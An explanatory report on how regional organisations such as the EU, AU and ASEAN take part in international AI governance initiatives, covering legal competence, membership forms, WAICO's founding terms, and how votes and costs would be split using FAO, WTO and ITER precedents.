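# Regional organisations as members of international AI safety and development initiatives

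## What is a regional body, and what does it mean for one to be a member?

A regional body is an organisation that the states of one region set up by treaty, such as the European Union (EU), the African Union (AU) or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Regional bodies take part in international arrangements on subjects such as fish stocks, mercury and climate, sometimes alongside their member states and sometimes in their place. In recent years governments have also created AI initiatives, which here means any standing international arrangement on artificial intelligence, whether a forum, a scientific panel, a testing network, a treaty or a joint development project. What a regional body can do in an AI initiative depends on what its members have allowed it to promise, and on the staff, money and expertise it can bring.

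Geography is only one way of choosing members. As Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly advanced economies, choose members by economic standing, while the EU and the AU choose them by location. The United Nations is open to every state. Unlike regional bodies, the G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so an agreement "with the G7" is an agreement with seven governments.

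The names of some regional groups and organisations are easy to confuse. According to the UNFCCC's *Party Groupings*, governments in UN climate talks form five regional groups, mainly to elect the officers who run the meetings, and sixteen negotiating groups. The African States group in these talks is a caucus of governments that cannot itself sign agreements, and it is distinct from the AU. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states that include all 27 EU members as well as Turkey and the United Kingdom. It is relevant here because it produced an AI treaty, which the EU helped to draft as a non-member.

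To join anything in its own name, a regional body needs legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, for example by signing a treaty or bringing a claim. The legal scholar Robert Schütze dates the recognition of this capacity for international organisations to 1949, when the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could claim damages for itself. ASEAN's members expressly gave it legal personality in Article 3 of the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). The charter took effect on 15 December 2008 and binds the member states, as Cambodia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *ASEAN Charter* (2021). Article 41 allows ASEAN to conclude agreements with countries and other organisations. Legal personality lets a body sign an agreement, but it doesn't establish whether the body or its member states control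 what the agreement promises.

### What the EU, the AU and ASEAN can do

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions from 0 to 5, giving one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, funding, a voting procedure and a clear line between members and outsiders. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, got 5, while the AU's Continental AI Strategy and ASEAN's guide on AI governance got 2 each. This gap reflects differences between the documents. As organisations, the AU and ASEAN have all five features and would also score 5. The EU differs from them in how much power its members have given up to it.

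The legal term for such a power is competence. Competence is exclusive when only the regional body may use it. It is shared when the member states may also act, so long as the regional body has not already done so. Article 3 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) puts five areas under exclusive EU competence: the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, and trade. France, for example, cannot sign its own tariff deal with Japan because only the EU can do so. Article 4 lists the internal market, the environment, energy and transport, among others, as shared. Research is an exception, because the EU may run research programmes without ever preventing member states from running their own.

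The division of powers between the EU and its member states also changes over time. Under Article 3, the EU gains exclusive power over any international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope", so each new EU law can reduce the member states' power to make treaties on the same subject. Before the AI Act, an agreement on safety requirements for AI would have been largely a matter for the member states. Now the EU alone may have the power to conclude such an agreement if it affects the Act's rules. The main exception is national security, which remains the responsibility of the member states and includes much of what governments worry about in advanced AI.

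Member states of the AU and ASEAN have a duty to try to agree, but they have not transferred authority over any subject to either organisation. Under the AU's Constitutive Act, ministers "co-ordinate and take decisions on policies" of common interest, including science and technology, and one of the Union's aims is to defend African common positions. ASEAN's members undertake to coordinate and to "endeavour to develop common positions".

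The three rank in a different order on how they take decisions, with the AU closer to the EU than one might expect. Most EU laws need the approval of an elected parliament and a qualified majority of member states, meaning 55% of them with 65% of the population. Foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity. The AU's heads of state and its ministers seek consensus and, failing that, decide by a two-thirds majority, so 37 of the 55 members can outvote the rest. ASEAN, which has eleven members according to its January 2026 reprint of the charter, works by consultation and consensus. If consensus fails, the leaders' summit may choose another way to make the decision. For economic commitments, the "ASEAN Minus X" formula lets some members hold back while the others go ahead, but using it also requires consensus.

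Regional bodies differ in how far their decisions bind their members. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, and courts enforce it. The AU formally has strong powers, since Article 23 of its Constitutive Act lets the heads of state punish a member that ignores Union decisions and policies, even by cutting its transport and communications links. But the AU's AI strategy, as Natorski describes it, mostly calls on governments to write their own strategies, and it is hard to see how a state could breach it. ASEAN's charter requires members to take all necessary measures, including legislation, to carry it out. A serious breach goes to the summit, which normally decides by consensus and includes the state at fault. National law takes precedence over ASEAN's AI guides.

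Finally, regional bodies differ in what their central staff can do without the member states' permission. The European Commission represents the EU abroad on most subjects outside foreign and security policy, and its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. But even in trade, which is an exclusive EU competence, the Commission needs the member states' permission to open talks, as EU Monitor's *Trade agreement* explains. The AU Commission is a secretariat, and the heads of state decide its functions. ASEAN's Secretary-General may present ASEAN's views to outsiders only within approved guidelines and a mandate. The ASEAN Secretariat could not accept a seat in an AI initiative by itself, because the council of foreign ministers decides which outside organisations ASEAN takes part in.

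### Regional economic integration organisations and mixed agreements

Most treaties were written for states, and the EU is not a state. The usual solution is a clause that admits a regional economic integration organisation (REIO), the treaty term for a regional body to which states have transferred competence and which may therefore join a treaty itself. Definitions vary slightly. Under the United Nations climate convention, a REIO must have competence over the convention's subject. The Minamata Convention on mercury, the main example in InforMEA's *Mini Course on Regional Economic Integration Organizations* (2022), specifies that the member states must have transferred that competence. The Energy Charter Treaty's definition, reproduced in the University of Oregon's treaty database, is the strictest because it also requires the authority to make decisions that bind the members.

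InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, concluded that in practice only the EU met the legal test, and that organisations such as the AU and ASEAN did not. It wrote this when the EU still had 28 members, but its reason was that member states had not transferred competence to the other organisations, and the AU and ASEAN founding texts contain no such transfer. The clauses do not mention the EU, so African or Southeast Asian states could make their own organisation qualify by giving it power over, for example, safety rules for AI products. The word "economic" is not essential either. The UN disability convention has a near-identical clause without it, and that wording would suit an AI treaty about safety or rights.

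When the EU joins a treaty, its member states often join as well. EUR-Lex's *International agreements* describes such a mixed agreement as one that the EU and its member states conclude jointly where they share competence. If the EU's exclusive powers cover only part of a treaty, the member states have to commit to the rest. For example, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994) approved the climate convention for what was then the European Community, using the treaty's REIO clause, and the member states ratified it too. Sometimes only some of the member states join, which lawyers call "incomplete" mixity, as Max-EuP 2012's *External Competence of the EU* notes.

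Some agreements are mixed, meaning that both the EU and its member states are parties, even though the EU could legally have signed alone. Critics say this makes other countries put up with the EU's internal complications for no good reason. Odermatt (2020) replies in *Facultative mixity in the international legal order* that those countries have repeatedly consented, and have even asked the EU to declare which powers are its own. This is a fair description of existing treaties, but a weaker argument for a new AI arrangement among a few powerful states, since the EU's participation in more than 60 environmental agreements does not oblige the United States or China to accept the same set-up again.

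### Forms of participation

A member belongs to an organisation and a treaty binds its parties. Below that come several weaker kinds of presence.

| Form | What the regional body can do | What it needs | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole member, in place of its states | Vote and take on duties alone | Exclusive competence, or member states willing to stay out | The EU in many regional fisheries organisations |
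| Member beside its states | Take on duties for its part of the subject | Legal personality and a rule that admits organisations; in treaties, usually REIO status | The EU in the Minamata Convention |
| Observer | Attend and usually speak, without a vote | Accreditation by the host body | The AU at the UN General Assembly |
| Part of a delegation | Advise, or speak from a state's seat | The consent of the state concerned | Commission staff supporting the country that holds the EU presidency |
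| Informal guest | Attend a meeting on the host's terms | An invitation | The AU at G20 summits before it became a member in 2023 |

The meaning of "member" depends on the setting. The AU was promoted to a full seat in the G20, a forum of large economies, without any transferred competence, because the G20 makes no law and so does not require its members to hold legal powers. REIO status matters for treaties, but a forum's existing members can admit whom they like.

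When a regional body sits alongside its own member states, it may be unclear who speaks. EU law requires unity in international representation, but *The Requirement of Unity in EU International Representation* shows that the EU's Court of Justice has treated this sometimes as a principle and sometimes as only an objective. The statuses below full membership are not clear-cut either. ASEAN distinguishes dialogue partners, sectoral dialogue partners, development partners, special observers and guests among the outsiders at its own meetings, and it can also invite people with no status. The African Union admits outside parties to its summits only exceptionally and for a specific purpose.

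### What AI initiatives do, and which seat fits

The usual way of sorting AI initiatives by purpose comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed four institutions based on older models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance, like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A Frontier AI Collaborative, modelled on the vaccine alliance Gavi, would acquire or build advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for technical safety work, like the physics laboratory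 CERN. The paper's list of possible participants includes governments, companies and universities, but not regional bodies.

Events since 2023 suggest a slightly different classification. In November 2024 governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes (the Network), which works on testing and measurement and makes no binding rules, so it helps to separate testing and standards from rule-making and enforcement. The Collaborative and the Safety Project can be combined, because both are essentially ways to share money, computing power and staff. This gives four types of initiative: those that build scientific consensus, those that test and set standards, those that make and enforce rules, and those that develop and share technology. Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023) makes finer divisions, with seven models, and *International Agreements on AI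 Safety* (2025) treats auditing and the verification of compliance as separate processes, but four types are enough to show where a regional body's legal powers matter.

Membership rights such as voting matter little in a scientific panel. Under the IPCC model, states nominate experts, and Ho and colleagues worry mainly that politics will influence the science. They want broad geographic representation at the top and mostly scientists in the working groups. A regional body can help find those scientists, especially where few governments have a specialist to spare, and it can do that as an observer. If it had a vote and used it to push its members' agreed position on a scientific finding, it would do harm.

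Testing requires people who can evaluate a model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) expected the EU's AI Office to represent the EU at the Network's first meeting, although the office is not called a safety institute. Full membership makes sense for such an office because the exchange is technical and commits nobody to new law. A secretariat without evaluators would have little to contribute, so observer status probably suits it better. Any member state with its own institute, such as Singapore in ASEAN, would continue to represent itself.

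Competence becomes decisive when an initiative sets rules. Ho and colleagues describe a range of oversight, from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, through ICAO-style audits of national regulators, to inspections of large data centres. Nuclear precedents are popular for this kind of work, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), though critics object that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement. Where EU law already governs the subject, the EU's 27 member states might not be able to accept the obligations lawfully if the EU is left out. Ho and colleagues also suggest that states might block AI imports from countries without certification, much as they refuse flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. An EU member could hardly impose such a ban alone, because trade policy belongs to the EU. The AU or ASEAN would have the opposite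 problem, because unless its member states signed as well, it would be promising conduct that only they can deliver.

Joint development is legally easy for the EU, because its research powers do not displace those of its members and both can join, but choosing the participants is harder. Ho and colleagues think a technology-sharing body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, and a safety laboratory might have to restrict membership to protect the models it studies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes a US-led partnership of allies to train the most advanced systems. Schemes like these choose their members individually, whereas a regional body brings in all of its members at once. A project that wants only eight of ASEAN's eleven states may therefore prefer to deal with those eight directly.

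## Which AI initiatives admit regional bodies today, and on what terms?

At the end of 2026, the EU has its own place in most of the AI initiatives that wealthy democracies have set up. The AU has a full seat in the G20, and one of its commissioners sits on an advisory commission on AI under a UN agency. ASEAN itself belongs to none of the initiatives below, although several of its member states do. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026, appears to offer regional bodies observer status at most.

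| AI initiative | Entry rule | Regional bodies present | Their status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | No formal rule at its launch | EU | Member, beside France |
| AI summit declarations | The host government's invitation | EU; AU Commission at Paris in 2025 | Signatory of a non-binding text |
| G7 | Closed group of seven states | EU | Full participant, outside the count of seven |
| G20 | Agreement of the existing members | EU and AU | Members |
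| OECD | Existing members invite states after a review | EU | Participant without a vote |
| Global Partnership on AI | Commitment to shared values | EU | Member |
| UN Scientific Panel | The General Assembly appoints individual experts | None | No seats for organisations |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | No separate seats | May take part beside governments |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Personal invitation | AU | One commissioner among forty members |
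| Council of Europe AI treaty | Open to the Council's member states and some others | EU | Signatory in its own name |
| WAICO | Any state, with the approval of WAICO's Council | None | Observer status possible |

The table includes only places that a regional body holds in its own name, so Kenya's seat in the Network, for example, does not count as a seat for the AU.

### The Network and the summit declarations

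States in the same region take part in the Network in different ways. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an account of the December 2025 meeting at which the United Kingdom became coordinator, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has its own seat and is also represented by the EU. The other 26 EU states, including Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU. Kenya and Singapore are members, but their regional bodies, the AU and ASEAN, are not.

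Germany and Italy came close to having their own seats in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were among the ten countries that agreed with the EU to launch it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. By the first meeting that November, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy were to attend only as part of the EU, according to Adan, Guest and Araujo's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). This reduced the number of European places, including the United Kingdom's, from five to three.

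Shortly before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible or for making decisions, and that it was closer to a gathering than to an organisation. This suited the EU, because nobody had to ask whether a body other than a state could be a member. But without a charter, the EU's place depends on the goodwill of the other nine members.

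The same paper proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with a safety institute or an "equivalent" national body, and they would vote. Associate members would be countries whose safety work is still at an early stage. Observers would include international organisations, companies and universities. Taken literally, this wording would demote the EU, a founding member, to observer, because its AI Office is not a national body. The wording is probably just imprecise, since the paper treats the EU as an ordinary member elsewhere, but a charter that copied it would leave the EU without a vote.

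Adan and colleagues also relay a suggestion that regional safety institutes could represent many countries, which would save each of them from building its own. The AU and ASEAN now lack a technical reason for a seat. An African or Southeast Asian institute would give them that reason, but it would first need funding and staff.

The summit declarations are easier to join because they are political texts that bind nobody, so an organisation's legal powers do not matter. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 alongside more than two dozen countries, including some of its own member states. Both the EU and the AU Commission signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. Signing can also lead to membership of a standing network, as it did for the EU six months after it signed the Seoul text. Signing was not a condition of entry, however, since Kenya joined the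 network without having signed at Seoul.

### The G7, the G20 and the OECD

The EU was taking part in the G7 decades before the group began working on AI. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission attend the summits and join in the final statements, but the EU is not counted among the seven members and has no turn in the rotating presidency. On these terms it took part in the Hiroshima Process, which in 2023 produced a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. According to the Council of the EU, the G7 followed this with plans in 2024 for a brand to support the code, a roadmap in 2025 to help companies adopt AI, and a statement in June 2026 that conversational AI should have safety settings for children switched on by default. France, Germany and Italy are represented both as G7 members and through the EU, while the other 24 EU states are represented only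 through the EU.

Both the EU and the AU are members of the G20. The AU received its seat at the New Delhi summit in September 2023, where the leaders also agreed to pursue a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. Until then, South Africa had been the only African member. In 2025 the G20's leaders welcomed the AI for Africa initiative. South Africa held the presidency that year, and the host has a large say in the agenda, so the timing is weak evidence that the AU's membership led to the initiative. ASEAN's rotating chair usually attends G20 summits as a guest.

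The OECD is a treaty organisation whose members are states. A protocol to its founding convention lets the European Commission take part in the OECD's work with more access than an ordinary observer, but without a vote. The EU has also endorsed the OECD's AI Principles, which are non-binding standards from 2019.

The EU was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 around human rights and shared democratic values. In 2024 the partnership merged its work with the OECD's. The two now share a programme, but the EU is a full member of the partnership, the looser organisation, and a non-voting participant in the OECD. This difference comes from the OECD's 1960 convention rather than from any rule about AI.

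### The UN bodies and the ITU's commission

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members are experts who serve in a personal capacity, so neither states nor regional bodies such as the EU can have a seat. The Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, is a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) points out that these UN processes cannot produce binding rules. Since they involve no votes or obligations, it matters much less whether a regional body attends as a member or as a guest.

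Regional bodies can also address UN organs to which they do not belong. In September 2025, the President of the European Council, António Costa, spoke at a Security Council session on AI, although the EU cannot be a member of the Security Council. He called for international rules as ambitious as the AI Act, but those present were not obliged to consider his proposal.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched its AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026. The commission has forty members from governments, companies and international organisations, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is co-chair (Munga, 2026, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*). Its members include the African Union (AU) Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy. The digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo are also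 members, and together they give Africa the commission's largest group of policymakers. Munga sees a chance for them to coordinate around the priorities in the AU's AI strategy.

That is plausible, but the commission can only make recommendations. Its predecessor, a commission on broadband, issued more than seventy over fifteen years but missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online. By the ITU's figures, only 36 percent of people in Africa use the internet. Munga hopes the new commission's corporate members will help raise private money for AI in developing regions, where a proposed 60-billion-dollar Africa AI Fund has not yet started. The AU's commissioner can urge the companies to help, but has no budget or vote on the commission to back up the request.

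### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members.

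"Founding member" overstates a signatory's status at this stage, because a signature does not bind a state until it ratifies. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China was the first signatory to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and deal with AI's risks. Its work covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help states build skills, and align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Its only two organs are a Council of member states, which takes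 the decisions and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and a Secretariat, which carries the decisions out.

The Council can meet only if two-thirds of all members are present. It decides by consensus or, if all efforts at consensus fail, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 14 could carry a decision (Magliveras puts the number at 13). With three members, two could hold a valid meeting. Magliveras worries that an organisation that starts this small would hardly be multilateral. The early meetings matter especially to regional bodies because the Council still has to write its rules of procedure, and a few early ratifiers could decide what observers may do before most signatories have ratified.

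Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project on standards in China, explains that the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. The natural reading is that the EU, the AU and ASEAN can be observers but not members. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions a clause for regional economic integration organisations, which would have let the EU join.

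A regional body and WAICO could still be useful to each other even if the body has no seat. WAICO's listed functions include cooperating with other international organisations, and its budget can take contributions from them if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. The AU could therefore run a joint training programme with WAICO, or help pay for one, but it would have no say in the Council.

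The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping named ASEAN, the Arab League and the AU as bodies with which China wanted to cooperate on AI, and announced 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). This offer came from China, not WAICO, so a regional body that accepts it gains no standing in WAICO.

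For now, regions take part in WAICO only through their individual states. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly former Soviet states, reported in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that six of its members had joined. SESEC's list of 37 signatories includes seven of ASEAN's eleven members, thirteen of the AU's 55 and none of the EU's 27.

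Magliveras thinks the EU will never be interested in WAICO because it already has binding AI rules. But the AI Act did not stop the EU from joining the Network or signing the Council of Europe's treaty, and a large regulator might well want a say in a body that aims to align technical standards. Rivalry between China and the West explains the EU's absence at least as well.

### A map of fifteen instruments

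The most systematic comparison of these entry rules is the coding by Guey and colleagues, which they published in June 2026, a month before the WAICO signing. For each of their fifteen instruments and institutions, they recorded what a state needs in order to get in: shared values, capability, location in a region, or nothing beyond being a state. In practice they used a fifth label, "club", for the BRICS group of emerging economies and for the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They rated breadth of membership from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. They also scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much weight it gives to several principles, and combined five of these into a single number:

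orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The scale runs from −2 to +3. The EU's AI Act scores −2, with full marks for rights and safety and none for sovereignty, development or openness. The AU's AI strategy scores +1.5 and ASEAN's guide scores 0, so by this measure the three main regional bodies want rather different things from AI governance. WAICO scores +2, the total a text would get with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and half marks for rights and safety. The Network scores −1, with a breadth of only 0.25.

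Guey and colleagues' main finding is that WAICO's design combined universal membership, no test of values and a focus on development, which no existing organisation did. Only China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 came close, and it is a declaration rather than an organisation. They conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance, built around sovereignty and development, while the Western-led bodies stress rights and safety.

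How empty that corner of the map looks depends on where its boundary is drawn. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also universal, has the top score for development and scores +1 overall, only half a point below the Chinese initiative. The paper separates the UN bodies because they base their work on human rights. That distinction is fair, but it is a judgement about content that the coordinates alone don't establish. The formula also adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gives them all equal weight scores +1, not zero.

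The paper's three predictions about WAICO held at the July signing. As predicted, members came mostly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and Article 10 sets no political condition for entry. The paper also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and of the 37 states on SESEC's list, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Kenya is the only signatory that also belongs to the Network. These were fairly safe predictions, since China had been describing WAICO in these terms for a year.

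Guey and colleagues' score for WAICO's machinery is already out of date. They gave WAICO 1 out of 5 because in June it had little more than a name and a host city. The agreement now provides for all five features they counted, which would raise the score to 5 on paper, but hardly any of them are operating.

The method's main weakness is that it codes how states gain admission but does not establish whether regional bodies can join. It also relies on institutions' documents rather than their practice. The Network, for example, is coded as selecting members by their values, though it had no formal selection rule at its launch. The scores rest on the researchers' judgement, and they have not yet tested whether other coders would reach the same scores. The fifteen cases are also a small part of the field, since an earlier inventory counted more than a hundred institutions.

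### Why clubs admit the EU and open organisations do not

Comparing the paper's entry codes with the table of seats fills part of that gap. Four of the fifteen cases select members by values: the Global Partnership on AI, the Network, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024). The EU takes part in all four in its own name, but it is not a full member of any of the four cases open to every state: WAICO, China's 2023 initiative, UNESCO's recommendation, and the UN's panel and dialogue.

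Organisations described as open to everyone are usually open to every state. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). If seats belong to nations, a regional body has no obvious claim to one, and states outside the region may think that giving it a seat gives its members a second vote. A club that admits members by invitation isn't bound by this principle, so its members can invite whoever they find useful.

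Neither the AU nor ASEAN is in any of the four value-based bodies, so the pattern shows openness to the EU rather than to regional bodies in general. Part of the reason is that the EU took part in the G7, the G20 and the OECD's work long before these groups took up AI. Earlier participation can't explain its place in the Global Partnership or the Network, which were new. The EU brought money and a large market to both, and it also brought the Network an office with technical staff and legal powers over AI companies.

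The AU's seats in the G20 and on the ITU's commission rest instead on whom it represents. It had a strong claim to be heard because it speaks for 55 states, only one of which is a G20 member itself. Neither seat required it to test models or enforce rules. ASEAN could make a similar claim for its eleven states, but Indonesia is already in the G20 and Singapore is in the Network, which may have made a separate ASEAN seat seem less urgent.

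The UN climate convention is open to every state and also admits regional economic integration organisations, a well-known model that WAICO's founders could have copied. They did not, but the omission makes little difference today because the AU and ASEAN would not have qualified under such a rule and the EU has not asked to join.

The omission would matter if WAICO began to write binding rules and some EU states wanted to take part. Those states might not be free to accept rules on matters that the AI Act covers, and the EU could not join to accept them instead. The EU has worked around a similar problem at the International Labour Organization, which also admits only states, by authorising its member states to ratify labour conventions in the EU's interest. Doing the same for WAICO would require the EU's governments to agree that membership of a Chinese-led organisation was in the EU's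 interest.

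## How are votes, costs and liability divided between a regional body and its member states?

If an AI initiative admitted both the EU and its member states, the founders would have to decide how many votes Europe gets, who pays Europe's share and whom the other members can hold to account. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has some of the most detailed rules on this, because it amended its constitution in 1991 to admit the European Community, the EU's predecessor.

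### Votes

The *Constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations* (1945), as amended, allows a regional body to apply for FAO membership if most of its member states already belong. The member states must also have given the body competence over some of the FAO's subjects, including the power to make decisions that bind them. The body submits a declaration of competence with its application, listing the subjects its states have transferred. The FAO presumes that the states keep competence over any subject not listed. Admission requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

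At an FAO meeting, on a matter within its competence, the EU may cast as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote there, normally 27. The EU and its member states may not both vote on the same matter. A vote that a regional body casts for its members is called a bloc vote. An FAO member that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote, and if this happened to one EU state, the bloc vote would fall to 26. On this wording, a state entitled to vote still counts towards the total when its delegation is absent.

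Before each meeting, the FAO's general rules require the EU and its member states to announce who has competence over each agenda item and who will vote on it. At an AI agency with the same rule, the EU would probably vote on a testing standard for products that the AI Act covers, while the 27 governments would vote separately on military AI. Many agenda items would cover both kinds of subject. In 1993 the Council of the EU let the member states vote on an FAO agreement about fishing vessels on the high seas. The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that the European Community should have voted instead.

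The World Trade Organization's (WTO) *Article IX Decision-Making* also gives the EU as many votes as it has member states in the WTO, and a footnote caps the combined votes of the EU and its states at that number. The WTO doesn't divide agenda items between the EU and its states or require a declaration of competence. It can leave the division vague because its members try to decide by consensus and hardly ever vote, and because trade is an exclusive EU competence anyway.

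Both formulas count only states that are members in their own right, which can produce odd results. The Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce and share books for blind readers, also gives a regional body as many votes as it has member states that are parties. But KEI (2024), a group that works on intellectual property, pointed out that no EU state had ratified the treaty in its own name. Read literally, the formula gives the EU no votes. In the Network, the same formula would give the EU and France one vote between them, because France is the only EU state with its own seat. The FAO's entry rule would keep the EU out of the Network, since most EU states are not members.

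The FAO deals with this problem in the treaties that countries conclude under its constitution. If a regional body joins one of these treaties without its member states, and the other parties have one vote each, the body also gets one vote.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is Europe's only member of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Euratom is legally separate from the EU but has the same member states. The other ITER members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The ITER agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires unanimity for the biggest decisions, such as appointing the director-general, setting the total budget and admitting new members. On most other matters, the members seek consensus and, if that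 fails, cast votes weighted to reflect their contributions rather than the number of states they represent.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) includes draft rules that give Euratom three votes during construction and each other member one. A decision requires six of the nine votes, so Euratom needs three allies to pass a decision and one to block it.

### A €110 million testing agency

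Suppose that the EU and six other countries set up an AI testing agency with a budget of €110 million a year, and that they copy ITER's construction shares. Europe pays 5/11 and each of the others pays 1/11:

5/11 × €110 million = €50 million

1/11 × €110 million = €10 million

The European Commission explained that Euratom had agreed to pay 50 percent of ITER's construction costs and each of the six other members 10 percent, which adds up to 110 percent. The negotiators therefore divided the estimated cost into elevenths and treated the extra tenth as a reserve, which the members can use only by unanimous decision. The ITER Organization's *ITER Members* now puts Europe's share at 45.6 percent, or about 5/11.

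The table shows the votes Europe would have in the testing agency under each voting formula. The FAO and WTO rows apply if all 27 EU states join alongside the EU.

| Formula | Europe's votes | Votes of the six others | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAO, on a matter for the EU | 27, cast together | 6 | 82% |
| FAO, on a matter for the states | 27, cast separately | 6 | 82% if they agree |
| WTO | 27 | 6 | 82% |
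| ITER, construction | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| ITER, operation | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| One vote per member, EU without its states | 1 | 6 | 14% |

None of these voting shares is close to the 45 percent of the budget that Europe pays. The FAO formula is tolerable in the FAO, where 27 votes are about 14 percent of the total, but it would be absurd in an agency this small. The FAO sets the level of its budget by a two-thirds majority. The EU itself cannot vote on it, but its 27 governments can, and here they could pass any budget and bill the other six countries. ITER's formula deliberately gives Europe less voting weight than its contribution. The Commission described the aim as respecting contributions without giving any single member a predominant position.

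Construction shares may be the wrong ones to copy, though. Euratom agreed to pay such a large share because it hosts the reactor, and a testing agency is more like a working laboratory than a building site. Once ITER is operating, Euratom is due to pay 34 percent, Japan and the United States 13 percent each, and the other four members 10 percent each. On a budget of €110 million, Europe would pay €37.4 million, the two members with 13 percent shares €14.3 million each, and the rest €11 million each. A decision would need 11 of the 20 votes from at least four members. Europe and the two 13 percent members would have 12 votes but still need a fourth member. To block a decision, Europe would need two allies instead of one.

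### Finding the money

Under FAO rules, Europe's €50 million would come entirely from the member states, which pay the ordinary contributions. A regional body pays the FAO only for the administrative and other expenses of its own membership. In ITER, by contrast, Euratom owes the whole European share and provides it through Fusion for Energy, an agency in Barcelona. According to the agency's founding decision on EUR-Lex, its money comes from Euratom, from France as the host state, and from annual fees and voluntary payments by its other members.

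The 2006 deal limited the common European budget to 40 percent of ITER's construction costs, out of the 50 percent that Euratom had agreed to cover. At the same ratio, the EU budget would pay at most €40 million of the testing agency's €50 million, and the host country and other governments would have to pay the rest. Fusion for Energy's *Budget 2026* (2026) shows France contributing €169.7 million out of €1.02 billion, or about 17 percent.

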